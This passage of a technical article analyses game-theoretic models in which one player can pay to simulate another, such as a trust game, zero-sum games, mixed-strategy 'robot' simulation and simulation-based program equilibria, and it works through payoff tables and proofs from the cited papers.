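In the only equilibrium of the base game, the client trusts two times in three and the supplier cheats three times in four. The client's payoff is 0.75 and the supplier's is 2.67. Because the supplier's behaviour is so uncertain, simulating it is worth 0.75 to the client. At any positive simulation cost c below 0.75, the simulation game has a single equilibrium, in which the client simulates one time in four and otherwise trusts, while the supplier cheats with probability c. The client then gets 3 − 3c and the supplier gets 3, so both gain, and there is no worse equilibrium. The old equilibrium disappears because it depended on the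 supplier being unpredictable.

P1's gain also depends on learning P2's exact action. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in games without certain ties, a pure strategy can be the best commitment, pure or mixed, only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with the other player's best response. In a generalised trust game, the best pure commitment never forms such an equilibrium. P2 would therefore prefer to commit to a mixed strategy if it could, as Bobble does in the Stackelberg equilibrium. P2 cannot do this under pure-strategy simulation because P1 sees the result of the randomisation.

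### Only the simulator gains: zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose P1 gets v and P2 gets −v in the equilibria of the base game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for any simulation cost, P1 gets at least v and P2 gets at most −v in every equilibrium of the simulation game.

P1 cannot do worse, because it can ignore the option to simulate and still guarantee v. When P1 simulates, it chooses its best reply, which is the worst one for P2.

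The paper's example is a guessing game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, P2 pays 1 to P1, and otherwise P1 pays 1 to P2. With N = 10, both players choose at random in equilibrium, so P1 guesses correctly one time in ten and loses 0.8 on average. If P1 pays c to simulate P2, it always guesses correctly, so it gets 1 − c and P2 gets −1. P1 is willing to simulate at any cost up to 1.8. At a cost of 1.5, simulating lowers P2's payoff by 1.8, from 0.8 to −1, but raises P1's by only 0.3, from −0.8 to −0.5, because the other 1.5 goes to the fee.

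P2 loses because P1 learns the number, not just the probabilities. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) explains that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy always gets at least as much as in its best Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its own part of that equilibrium. A player who can commit only to pure strategies has no such guarantee.

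Leonardos and Melolidakis show that commitment, even to a mixed strategy, also gives the leader no more than its equilibrium payoff in *weakly unilaterally competitive* games, in which a player who gains by changing strategy never makes the other player better off. P2 therefore cannot gain in these games when P1 gets paid to simulate, because the result is then a pure commitment by P2. The equivalence between commitment and equilibrium payoffs fails for several other generalisations of zero-sum games, so a game being roughly competitive does not guarantee it.

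### Only the simulated player gains

Kovařík and colleagues use the following *commitment game* to show that the option to simulate can harm the player who has it.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the base game, P2 does better by choosing left, whatever P1 does. P1 therefore chooses down, so P1 gets 2 and P2 gets 1. If P2 could commit to right, P1 would choose up, and P1 would get 1 and P2 would get 2.

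Simulation lets P2 act as if it had made this commitment. When P1 can simulate for free, there is an equilibrium in which P1 always simulates, P2 chooses right, and P1 gets 1 instead of 2. The original equilibrium still exists, but it is not trembling-hand perfect, because P1 would gain by simulating if P2 might choose right by mistake. If P1 receives a small payment for simulating, the original equilibrium disappears. With a payment of 0.1, P1 gets 1.1, which is still less than the 2 it would get if it could not simulate.

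Being able to decline to simulate does not protect P1. When simulation is free, simulating is at least as good for P1 as any other action, whatever P2 does, so P2 has no reason to believe a promise from P1 not to simulate. P1 would benefit from publicly giving up the ability.

A small fee does not solve the problem. At any positive cost below 2/3, there are three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | P1 | P2 | Payoffs |
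|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Down | Left | 2, 1 |
| Near the commitment outcome | Simulates half the time, otherwise up | Left with probability c/2, otherwise right | 1 − c/2, 2 |
| Near the original | Simulates half the time, otherwise down | Right with probability c, otherwise left | 2 − 2c, 1 |

Both new equilibria are worse for P1 than the original, and only the one near the commitment outcome is better for P2.

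As in the trust game, P2 would like to commit to an action that is not its best response. In the trust game, P2's commitment gives up an advantage over P1, but here it rules out P1's favourite outcome and forces P1 into a reply that leaves P1 worse off than before. For games with two actions per player, Leonardos and Melolidakis work out exactly when a mixed commitment by one player leaves the other worse off than in every Nash equilibrium.

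### Both players lose when cooperation depends on a secret

Suppose P1 invites P2 to join a startup. If P2 accepts, the business succeeds and is worth 100 to each of them. P2 puts the profit in an account protected by a four-letter password, and P1 can try to guess the password and steal the money. The payoffs are as follows, with P1's first.

| | P2 declines | P2 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| P1 does not guess | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
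| P1 guesses correctly | 0, 0 | 200, −10 |
| P1 guesses wrongly | 0, 0 | −999, 123 |

There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. P1 would need to be about 92 per cent sure of the password for a guess to be worthwhile, because a wrong guess sends P1 to jail. P2 therefore picks a password at random, P1 leaves the account alone, and both get 100.

If P1 simulates P2, it learns the password. Stealing then raises P1's payoff from 100 to 200, so P1 would simulate a partner who was sure to accept whenever simulation costs less than 100. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that P2 would expect this and refuse to collaborate, so both players would prefer simulation to be prohibitively expensive.

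When simulation has a positive cost c, P2 sometimes accepts. If P2 always refused, P1 would have no reason to simulate, and accepting would be safe. In equilibrium, P2 accepts with probability c/100 and P1 simulates with probability 10/11. P2 gets nothing on average and P1 gets c. If c is 50, for example, half of the proposals fail and P1 gets 50 instead of the 100 it would get if it couldn't simulate. P1's loss from being able to simulate grows as c falls.

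The original equilibrium breaks down because P2 relies on randomising to protect itself. The value of information at P2's equilibrium strategy is 100, so P1 has a reason to simulate at any lower cost. Low-cost simulation also destroys an equilibrium in which P2 randomises in the lawyer game, but both players benefit because P1 responds to honesty with trust. Here P1 responds to every possible password by stealing, so P2 has no way to cooperate that P1 would not exploit after learning the password.

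### Both players need a simulation cost in between

The last example of Kovařík and colleagues combines the guessing game with the joint project. Alice (P1) and Bob (P2) can each walk out, which leaves both with nothing. If they play, Bob chooses between two activities. One is a guessing game with so many numbers that Alice has almost no chance of winning unless she simulates Bob. The loser pays the winner 150. The other is the password-protected project, which gives each of them 100 if Alice doesn't steal.

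Without simulation, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. When simulation is free, Alice would win the guessing game but also steal the project's profits, so Bob walks out and both again get nothing.

Suppose instead that simulation costs 101. If Alice were certain that Bob had chosen the project, she would not pay 101 to gain an extra 100 by stealing. But she would gladly pay 101 to avoid losing 150 and win 150 instead. Let q be the probability that Bob chooses the guessing game. Alice's expected payoffs are

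trust: 100(1 − q) − 150q

simulate: 200(1 − q) + 150q − c

These are equal when q = (c − 100)/200, which is 1/200 at a cost of 101. If Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts, Bob's expected payoffs are

project: 100(1 − s) − 10s

guessing game: 150(1 − s) − 150s

They are equal when s = 5/19, or about 26 per cent. Alice then gets 98.75 and Bob gets about 71. Alice has already paid to check which activity Bob chose, and she steals the money whenever he chose the project, so Bob loses some of the project's value.

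Kovařík and colleagues give Alice's simulation rate as 1/4 and Bob's payoff as 75. These values would be correct if a theft left Bob with nothing rather than costing him 10. They also give 1/400 as the probability that Bob chooses the guessing game, but Alice's indifference condition requires 1/200.

The same calculation gives the best equilibrium for the players at other costs.

| Simulation cost | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
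|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 100 | c | 0 |
| Between 100 and 180 | 100 − 1.25(c − 100) | about 71 |
| Above 180 | 0 | 0 |

Both players gain only when simulation costs between 100 and 180. Below 100, Alice would steal from anyone sure to choose the project. Above 180, simulation costs too much to deter Bob from choosing the guessing game. Both players walking out is an equilibrium at every non-negative cost, so here too they may fail to reach the better outcome.

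Kovařík and colleagues point out that Bob would benefit if the guessing game were riskier for him. If losing it cost him 500 instead of 150, Alice would need to simulate only 9 per cent of the time to deter him. She would then steal from him less often, and his payoff would rise to about 90.

If Bob had to commit openly to one action, he would walk out, so the commitment outcome is no better than the base equilibrium, and this is not a generalised trust game. The commitment outcome predicts what happens when simulation is nearly free, but it may not reflect gains that exist only at higher simulation costs.

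### When the effect depends on the old equilibrium

In some games, whether simulation helps or hurts a player depends on which equilibrium the players would have reached without it. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, two friends want to meet at one of two cafés but disagree about which is better. P1 gets 6 and P2 gets 3 if they meet at the first café, P1 gets 3 and P2 gets 6 if they meet at the second, and both get 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either café is a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the friends often miss each other and average only 2 each.

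If P1 is paid to simulate, it always simulates. P2 then goes to its own favourite café, knowing that P1 will follow. Leaving the payment aside, P1 gets 3, which is less than it would get from meeting at its own favourite café, the same as from meeting at P2's, and more than from the mixed equilibrium. P2 is never worse off. Chicken has the same structure, because P2 can drive straight and rely on P1 to see this and swerve.

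In a Stag Hunt, each of two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares, which leaves both worse off. If P1 gets paid to simulate P2, P2 chooses the stag because P1 is sure to follow, and the hare equilibrium disappears. Hunters who would otherwise have hunted hares are both better off. Simulation still doesn't help by the standard that a new equilibrium must be better than every old one, because hunting the stag together was already an equilibrium.

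These effects require a subsidy. At any positive cost, both pure equilibria survive in all three games, although a low cost removes the mixed equilibria. Other ways of letting players move first have a similar effect. In *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993), each player can either commit early or wait and respond. Most mixed equilibria of the original game do not survive this change, but every pure equilibrium remains a possible outcome.

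### How much the simulated player can gain

In the new equilibrium of a generalised trust game, P2 gets exactly what it would get by committing openly to its best action. In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) defined the *value of pure commitment* and the *value of mixed commitment*, which measure how much a player benefits from being able to commit to a pure or mixed strategy, and a ratio that compares mixed with pure commitment. In the trust game, Bobble gets 25 from its best pure commitment and 50 from its best mixed one, so the ratio is 2. They examined extreme cases in several classes of games and averages over games with random payoffs.

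A small change to the trust game shows that there is no general limit to the relative gain. Suppose walking out gives each player 1 instead of zero. Bobble gets 1 in equilibrium and 25 by committing to cooperate, a 25-fold increase. If walking out gives each player 0.01, the increase is 2,500-fold. Pure commitment can also be harmful. In the guessing game with ten numbers, openly committing to a number would lower P2's payoff from 0.8 to −1. A useful bound therefore requires some restriction on the game. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, separately examines games given by payoff tables, sequential games, security games and routing games.

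These measures describe only the gain to the player who commits. The other player's gain depends on the game, even when the players compete directly. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) considers two players who divide their resources among several battlefields, where a player's chance of winning a battlefield rises with their share of the resources there. It identifies exactly when committing first leads to the same outcome as moving simultaneously. It also gives an example in which the player who moves second benefits from the leader's best commitment.

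### Recognising a generalised trust game

To apply the theorem about generalised trust games, one must know that the game is in that class. As the voting game showed, checking this is co-NP-hard because the definition compares the commitment outcome with every Nash equilibrium.

That result is an inference from the construction, and Kovařík and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. The tie condition in their theorem does not rule out the hard cases, because if the game inside the vote is the one built from a logical formula, any equally good replies P1 has to an action all give P2 the same payoff.

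Proving that a game is *not* a member can be much simpler, because one Nash equilibrium that gives either player at least as much as the commitment outcome is enough. The café games and the Stag Hunt are not members, since the commitment outcome in each is a Nash equilibrium. But non-membership does not determine whether simulation helps, as Alice and Bob's project shows.

These are worst-case results, and membership is often plain from the payoffs. Suppose P1 can either trust P2 or take an outside option that pays each player a fixed amount. Without ties, the game is a generalised trust game if

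- P2's most profitable action against a trusting P1 leaves P1 worse off than the outside option, and
- P2 has some other action that, if P1 trusts it, leaves both players better off than the outside option.

The first condition ensures that P1 never trusts P2 in equilibrium, because P2 would exploit any trust. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoffs as the outside option. The second condition ensures that commitment would make both players better off. Alice can check both conditions by reading one row of her table, no matter how many ways Bobble has to cooperate or cheat.

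Membership is also easy to check if repeatedly removing actions that are always worse than another leaves each player with one action. The remaining pair is the only Nash equilibrium, so only its outcome has to be compared with the commitment outcome. The constructed trust game in the previous section is an example.

For larger games, the payoff limits from correlated equilibria can also help here. A game is a generalised trust game if the commitment outcome gives both players more than these limits. A game that fails this test may still be a generalised trust game, because some correlated equilibria give higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium.

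## What changes when the simulated player's randomness cannot be predicted

In a generalised trust game, simulation that uses few resources adds an equilibrium that both players prefer, provided that P1 learns exactly which action P2 will take. But an AI agent might choose using physical randomness that no simulator can reproduce. P1 could then learn how likely each action is, but not which one P2 will take. This is called mixed-strategy simulation, and it doesn't help in a simple trust game.

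### Choosing a robot

Kovařík and colleagues describe the model with robots. Bob (P2) does not play the base game himself. He sends a robot, which takes each action with a fixed probability, and Alice (P1) can pay c to analyse it. If she does, she learns the robot's probabilities and best-responds to them, breaking ties in Bob's favour. Her payoff from simulating a robot with mixed strategy σ₂ is

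u₁(S, σ₂) = maxₐ u₁(a, σ₂) − c

Under pure-strategy simulation, she could instead fit her reply to the exact action the robot was about to take.

Bob can now send a robot that randomises when it acts, and he can also choose at random which robot to send. The difference matters because Alice can analyse the robot but not Bob. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Bob sends a robot that plays each move a third of the time. Alice gives up some of her payoff to learn that each move is equally likely, which doesn't help her. If Bob instead picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, Alice learns the move and wins every time. A player who doesn't simulate could not tell the two methods apart, because both produce each move a third of the time.

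Bob can also combine the two by sending the uniform robot 30 per cent of the time and the rock robot 70 per cent of the time. He then plays rock 80 per cent of the time overall. But Alice finds either a robot that always plays rock or one that plays it a third of the time, so she never sees the 80 per cent figure.

Bob would avoid randomising over robots in rock-paper-scissors because it gives Alice something to discover, but in some other games he cannot avoid it. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, found such a game while studying security patrols, where an attacker may not have watched long enough to learn how often guards visit each place. Chance rather than a fee determines whether the follower sees the leader's probabilities. The leader, who corresponds to Bob, chooses the row, and the leader's payoff comes first.

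| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

The leader does well only if the follower goes far left or far right. A follower who sees the probabilities goes far left if the leader plays up at least 8/9 of the time, and far right if the leader plays down at least 8/9 of the time. Suppose the follower sees the probabilities 99 per cent of the time. If the leader always sent a robot that plays up 8/9 of the time, the follower would go far left even without seeing them. The leader would then gain by sending a robot that plays down 8/9 of the time instead. A follower who saw the probabilities would go far right, which is just as good for the leader, and one who couldn't see them would go far left by mistake, which is better for the leader.

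In the only equilibrium, the leader therefore chooses between these two robots by a coin toss and gets about 9. A single robot that played up half the time would make the same moves on average, but a follower who saw its probabilities would choose left or right, and the leader would get only 0.5.

### Why cooperation collapses in the trust game

The trust game in the 2025 paper differs from Alice's deal with Bobble only in its payoffs. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which he can use to make a $40,000 profit. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are 20 each if she trusts him and he cooperates, −100 for her and 100 for him if he steals the money, and zero for both if she walks out. Simulating costs 2.

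If Alice could learn the robot's exact action, there would be an equilibrium in which she simulates 80 per cent of the time and trusts otherwise, while Bob defects 2 per cent of the time. She would get 17.6 and he would get 20.

Suppose Alice can learn only the probabilities, and Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. If Alice simulates it, trusting still gives her 18.8 on average, so she will trust it despite the 1 per cent risk of theft. Under pure-strategy simulation, she would have caught the robot whenever it was going to steal.

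If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it pays Alice 120q − 100 and Bob 100 − 80q, so Bob wants q to be as low as Alice will tolerate. When she decides whether to trust the robot, she has already paid the simulation fee and cannot get it back, so she compares trusting only with walking out. She therefore trusts any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3 per cent. At that minimum, Bob gets 33.3 and Alice gets 0, so she loses the fee. The robot would have to cooperate 85 per cent of the time, which pays her 2, for her to cover it.

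Replacing a more reliable robot with this one never hurts Bob. If Alice simulates, she trusts either robot, so Bob earns more with the one that defects more often. He also earns more with it if she trusts without simulating, and he earns the same if she walks out. Therefore, if there is any chance that she will simulate, he never sends a robot that cooperates more than 83.3 per cent of the time. But simulating a robot that cooperates no more often than that leaves her with −2 at best, so she doesn't simulate. This returns them to the base game, in which she walks out.

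Bob can no longer restore cooperation by mixing robots that always cooperate with robots that always defect, as he does in the equilibrium under pure-strategy simulation. If Alice simulated four times in five and otherwise trusted, either kind of robot would earn him 20. A robot that cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time would earn him 33.3, so he would send that one instead.

A lower fee doesn't help either, because the argument works for any positive fee c. If Alice broke ties against Bob, he could send a slightly more reliable robot and still keep her gain close enough to zero to be below the fee. If someone paid her to simulate, she would always do it, leading to the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob takes the entire gain from the deal.

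### Every old equilibrium survives

Under pure-strategy simulation, a low fee can remove equilibria of the base game in which P2 randomises, but Kovařík and colleagues show that under mixed-strategy simulation, every equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium at any positive fee.

Any base equilibrium (σ₁, σ₂) remains an equilibrium if P2 always sends one robot that plays σ₂ and P1 plays σ₁ without simulating. P1 is already best-responding to σ₂, so simulating would give P1 the same payoff minus c. P2 cannot gain by sending a different robot, because P1 doesn't simulate and σ₂ is already a best response to σ₁. Simulation now helps P1 only by revealing which robot P2 has sent, and this has no value if P2 always sends the same one.

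In the lawyer game from the previous section, pure-strategy simulation at a low cost removed the old equilibrium, in which the supplier cheats three times in four. If simulation reveals only probabilities, the supplier can send a robot that cheats at that rate, and the old equilibrium survives.

The lawyer game doesn't gain a new equilibrium either. The client would pay to simulate only if the supplier sometimes sent a robot that cheats less than three-quarters of the time, which she would rather trust, and sometimes sent one that cheats more. She trusts any robot that cheats up to three-quarters of the time, so the supplier would send a more honest one only if she often brought a lawyer without simulating, because honesty earns the supplier more than cheating does against a lawyer. But then a robot that cheats more than three-quarters of the time would do even worse, so the supplier never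 uses both kinds.

### When the simulated player sees the simulator's move

The collapse of the trust game is one case of a general theorem. Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which P1 takes an action, P2 sees it and responds, and both receive payoffs that depend on the two choices. They prove that adding mixed-strategy simulation to such a game never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every base equilibrium.

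P2 sees P1's action in the base game, but not whether P1 simulated. The trust game fits this setup even though its table shows simultaneous choices, because Bob's choice affects the payoffs only if Alice trusts him. It therefore makes no difference whether he chooses before or after she does.

The theorem also requires P2's response to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response would give both players more. The response doesn't have to be P2's best one. This condition allows Bob to repay the loan, which is better for Alice, or steal it, which is better for him. It rules out burning the money, because repaying it would be better for both.

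The proof works as follows.

1. Leaving ties aside, whenever P2 prefers one permitted response to another, P1 prefers the other. P2's best response to any action is therefore the worst one for P1. In the base game, P1 chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Call the resulting payoff v. P1 gets v in every base equilibrium.
2. With simulation, a robot is a complete plan that fixes a response, possibly a random one, to each of P1's actions. Suppose that P1 sometimes simulates and that P2 sometimes sends a robot against which P1 can get more than v, by playing some action a.
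3. P2 could send a harsher robot instead. It responds to every action other than a in the way that is worst for P1 and best for P2. Its response to a also shifts in P2's favour, but only until a gives P1 exactly v. No other action gives P1 more than v, so P1 still plays a after simulating. P2 gains whenever P1 simulates and loses nothing when P1 doesn't.
4. In equilibrium, P2 therefore never sends a robot that gives P1 more than v. Simulating earns P1 at most v − c, while P1 can get v without simulating. So P1 never simulates.

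The third step depends on P2 knowing P1's action. Suppose Alice could offer Bob either a large loan or a small one, and the robot knew which she had chosen. Bob could program it to steal every small loan and repay large ones five times in six. Alice could then no longer protect herself by making a small loan, and with a large one she would only break even on average.

The restriction to Pareto-optimal responses simplifies the proof but isn't needed for the conclusion. Let w be P1's payoff when P2 best-responds to every action, with ties broken in P1's favour. P1 gets w in one of the base equilibria. If a robot gave P1 more than w through some action a, P2 could gain by switching to best responses against all other actions and moving part of the way towards a best response against a, as in the third step. P1 therefore gets at most w − c from simulating in any equilibrium, which is less than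 the w it gets in that base equilibrium.

The requirement that P2 sees P1's action is more important. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, mixed-strategy simulation never helps in games where P2's action can depend on P1's, but the theorem covers only games where each player moves once and P2 sees exactly what P1 has done. If P2 doesn't see P1's action, the theorem doesn't apply, and simulation can help both players, as it does with the two identical trust games in the 2025 hardness proof. Mixed-strategy simulation can also fail to help when P2 doesn't see P1's action. For example, it changes nothing in the lawyer game, where the supplier acts without knowing whether the client has brought a lawyer.

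### Reducing infinitely many robots to a finite table

Bob can choose any cooperation rate between 0 and 1, so even the trust game has infinitely many possible robots. Pure-strategy simulation avoids this problem, because only the overall probability of each action matters and P2 gains nothing by randomising over robots. For mixed-strategy simulation, Kovařík and colleagues show that a finite list of robots is enough to produce every equilibrium payoff.

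The mixed strategies of P2 to which a particular action a is P1's best response form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners, because each comparison between a and another action is a linear inequality in P2's probabilities. P1 can play a against any robot in this region, and both players' payoffs after a simulation are then linear in the robot's probabilities.

Any robot in the region is a weighted average of the robots at the region's corners, so instead of sending a robot from the interior, P2 can choose a corner robot at random with the same weights. P1's average payoff from each action, including simulating, stays the same. P2's average payoff stays the same or rises, because P1 may be indifferent between several actions at a corner and breaks ties in P2's favour, so P2 needs only the corner robots.

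In the trust game, Alice walks out on robots with cooperation rates from 0 to 5/6 and trusts those with rates from 5/6 to 1. The corners of these ranges are 0, 5/6 and 1, so the game with simulation reduces to a table with three columns. Alice's payoff is listed first in each cell, and c = 2.

| | Always defects | Cooperates 5/6 of the time | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −100, 100 | 0, 33.3 | 20, 20 |
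| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | −2, 0 | −2, 33.3 | 18, 20 |

The collapse starts because Bob does better with the middle column than the right-hand one if Alice trusts or simulates with any positive probability. Once he stops using the right-hand column, Alice always does better by walking out than by simulating.

In larger games, the list of robots can be very long. For each non-empty set of cafés, the café game has one corner robot that leaves P1 indifferent between the cafés in that set. With n cafés, there are 2ⁿ − 1 such robots.

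The number of robots can grow exponentially, but the exact worst-case rate is less clear from the 2025 paper. When P1 has m actions and P2 has n, the paper gives an upper bound of the order of m² × 2ⁿ on the size of the finite game. But its full proof counts corners with a binomial coefficient that grows almost as fast as 4ⁿ, so the stated bound doesn't follow from the proof. The corners can also be counted directly. Each region is defined by m + n − 1 inequalities, and n − 1 of them hold exactly at a corner, so a region has at most (m + n − 1)! / (m! (n − 1)!) corners. When both players have ten actions, this limit is 92,378 per region, whereas 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Many of these combinations don't correspond to actual corners, so the direct count is also too high to give the exact rate.

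### How hard it is to find a simulation equilibrium

Every equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium when mixed-strategy simulation is added, so finding one equilibrium of the new game is no harder than finding one of the base game. Finding all of them is at least as hard as finding all the base equilibria, which Kovařík and colleagues note is NP-hard. The interesting problem is finding an equilibrium in which P1 actually simulates, and they leave its exact complexity open.

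Korzhyk and colleagues faced a similar problem, in which the leader could choose from infinitely many probability distributions. Their algorithm avoids listing them all by starting with a few and finding a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those. It then finds the leader's best response, among all distributions, to the follower's strategy in that equilibrium. If this response improves on the leader's current payoff, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats. They prove that the algorithm finishes after finitely many steps. In their experiments, it needed only a few distributions and ran quickly on games of reasonable size.

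The search for the leader's best distribution also works for simulation. Suppose P1 simulates with probability p and otherwise plays σ₁. For each action a, a linear program can find the robot that maximises

p × u₂(a, σ₂) + (1 − p) × u₂(σ₁, σ₂)

among those to which a is a best response. The best of these robots is P2's best reply. This takes one linear program for each of P1's actions, however many corners the regions have. The complete algorithm is less useful here, because it could stop at a base equilibrium in which P1 never simulates.

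The linear programs do let a computer check a proposed simulation equilibrium efficiently. P2 also never needs to randomise over more than m + 2 robots, where m is the number of P1's actions in the base game, because P1 cares only about the average payoff from each of those actions and from simulating. A simulation equilibrium therefore has a short description. Together, the short description and the efficient check put the problem of deciding whether one exists in NP, even though the list of robots is exponentially long, but they don't show how to find one.

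*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies a related model in which the follower can tell some of the leader's courses of action apart but not others. This partial observation makes computing a Stackelberg equilibrium NP-hard, even when the groups of actions that look alike are small. If the leader can also send signals, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time. Neither result answers the open question, because in mixed-strategy simulation P1 sees all of the robot's probabilities but must give up some payoff to see them.

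### Estimating the probabilities from samples

Someone who can run an AI agent but not read its code would have to estimate the probabilities of its actions by running it many times. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) considers a follower who sees only a finite number of draws from the leader's mixed strategy. The leader's best commitment against a perfectly informed follower can then perform badly, and in one example the leader loses the whole advantage of commitment.

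Bob's 83.3 per cent robot is vulnerable in the same way, because it leaves Alice indifferent between trusting it and not. Suppose she always runs the robot 100 times and trusts it if it cooperates at least 84 times. The 83.3 per cent robot would pass this test only about half the time, so it would earn Bob about 16.5 on average. A robot that cooperates 90 per cent of the time would pass about 98 per cent of the time and earn him about 27. Alice would then make an average profit of 8 whenever she trusted it. With a rule like this, a less accurate simulation would leave her better off than a perfect one.

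But Alice may have no reason to follow such a rule. If she were certain that Bob would send the 90 per cent robot, she would trust it without testing it, and he would then send one that always defects. As in Bagwell's model of noisy observation, a sample can influence her only if she is unsure what Bob has chosen. Kovařík and colleagues list simulation by repeated sampling as a problem for future work.

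## Players who simulate each other, and agents tested in simulation

In the games so far, only P1 could simulate. If P2 can simulate too, each player's prediction depends on the other's, and a simulation may contain further simulations. One way to make this precise is to let programs play for the players.

### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that receives the other players' source code and outputs an action. The actions determine the payoffs as in the base game. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by submitting a different one. Running another player's program does not reduce a player's payoff, and players cannot overrule their own programs after submitting them.

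The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance with these payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so without programs both defect and get 1. Suppose instead that both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Both then get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium.

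In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved which payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium. A combination of payoffs is possible exactly when the players could produce it by randomising independently and each gets at least their *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who best-responds to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses Tennenholtz's theorem as its benchmark.

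The theorem relies on comparing source code, which makes the equilibria fragile. If two people write slightly different versions of the copy-checking program, the versions defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. Another kind of program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but such proofs may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Running a program requires no understanding of how it works, so Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate their opponents.

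### Simulations that always end

The obvious program of this kind would run the other program and copy its action. But when two such programs play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither outputs an action. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with the following program.

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without simulating.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.

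The chain of simulations stops with probability ε at every level, so it is certain to end. If ε = 0.1, it contains nine simulations on average. The deepest program cooperates without simulating anything, the one above copies its move, and so on up to the real program. Two such programs therefore always cooperate with each other.

To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose P2 submits a different program, which cooperates with probability x. P1's program runs it with fresh random numbers, so P1 cooperates with probability

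y = ε + (1 − ε)x

and P2's expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above is

1 + 4y − x − xy

When ε = 0.1, P2 gets 3 by always cooperating, 2.92 by defecting one time in ten and only 1.4 by always defecting. Always cooperating is best for P2 if ε is at most 1/3. When ε = 0.4, P2 still gets less than 3 by always defecting, but slightly more than 3 by defecting one time in six. Small rates of defection are the hardest to deter because P1 may simulate a cooperative run of P2's program and then face a defection in the real game.

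### Which payoffs simulation can reach

Oesterheld's program can also follow rules other than copying. The resulting games correspond to repeated games in which each player remembers only the opponent's last move. With three players, however, each program has to simulate two others. If each does this with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end.

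Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program set the depth of its simulations in advance. Suppose first that all the programs can read the same list of random numbers. With ε = 0.1 and a list that starts 0.52, 0.83, 0.31, 0.04, the first number below ε comes after three others, so the program acts as if three rounds had already taken place. It runs all the players' programs on the list from 0.04 onwards, where they act immediately. It then runs them on the list from 0.31 onwards, where they respond to one earlier round, and from 0.83 onwards, where they respond to two. Finally, it responds to all three rounds. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds will follow its own.

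This process uses the results of the same simulations many times. If ε is below 1/2, rerunning them each time makes the expected running time infinite, even though the programs are certain to stop. Storing the results makes the expected time finite, and it grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

With a shared list, these programs can reach any payoffs that some random choice among the cells of the payoff table would produce, as long as every player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. This includes payoffs that require coordination, such as when two friends toss a coin to decide which café to visit together. The programs also detect and punish any use of private random numbers.

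Some of these payoffs cannot be achieved without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also try to steal, which pays 14 to each of the first two thieves in a fixed order and leaves everyone else with nothing. A single lawyer cannot stop a thief, but if two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Any two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9, so the 10 each gets from cooperating is above the minimax payoff.

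Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that steals with probability 3/4. She can base the choice on a random number that stays the same throughout another pirate's chain of simulations, so her program steals in all of those simulations or in none. Each of the other two then detects theft with probability 3/4. Without shared random numbers, they detect it independently of each other and of what she does in the real game. Hiring a lawyer works only if they both do it, and often only one of them detects theft, so pirate 1 still gets 10.75 on average, or 10.66 if they punish her by stealing instead. Both are more than the 10 she would get by cooperating.

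More elaborate simulations would not help the pirates. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the other players' programs only by running them, subject to a technical condition that stops a program from punishing others by running forever. Every such program has a random simulation depth. A program can steal only when its own depth is at least t, and another program can observe the theft only if its depth is at least t + 1.

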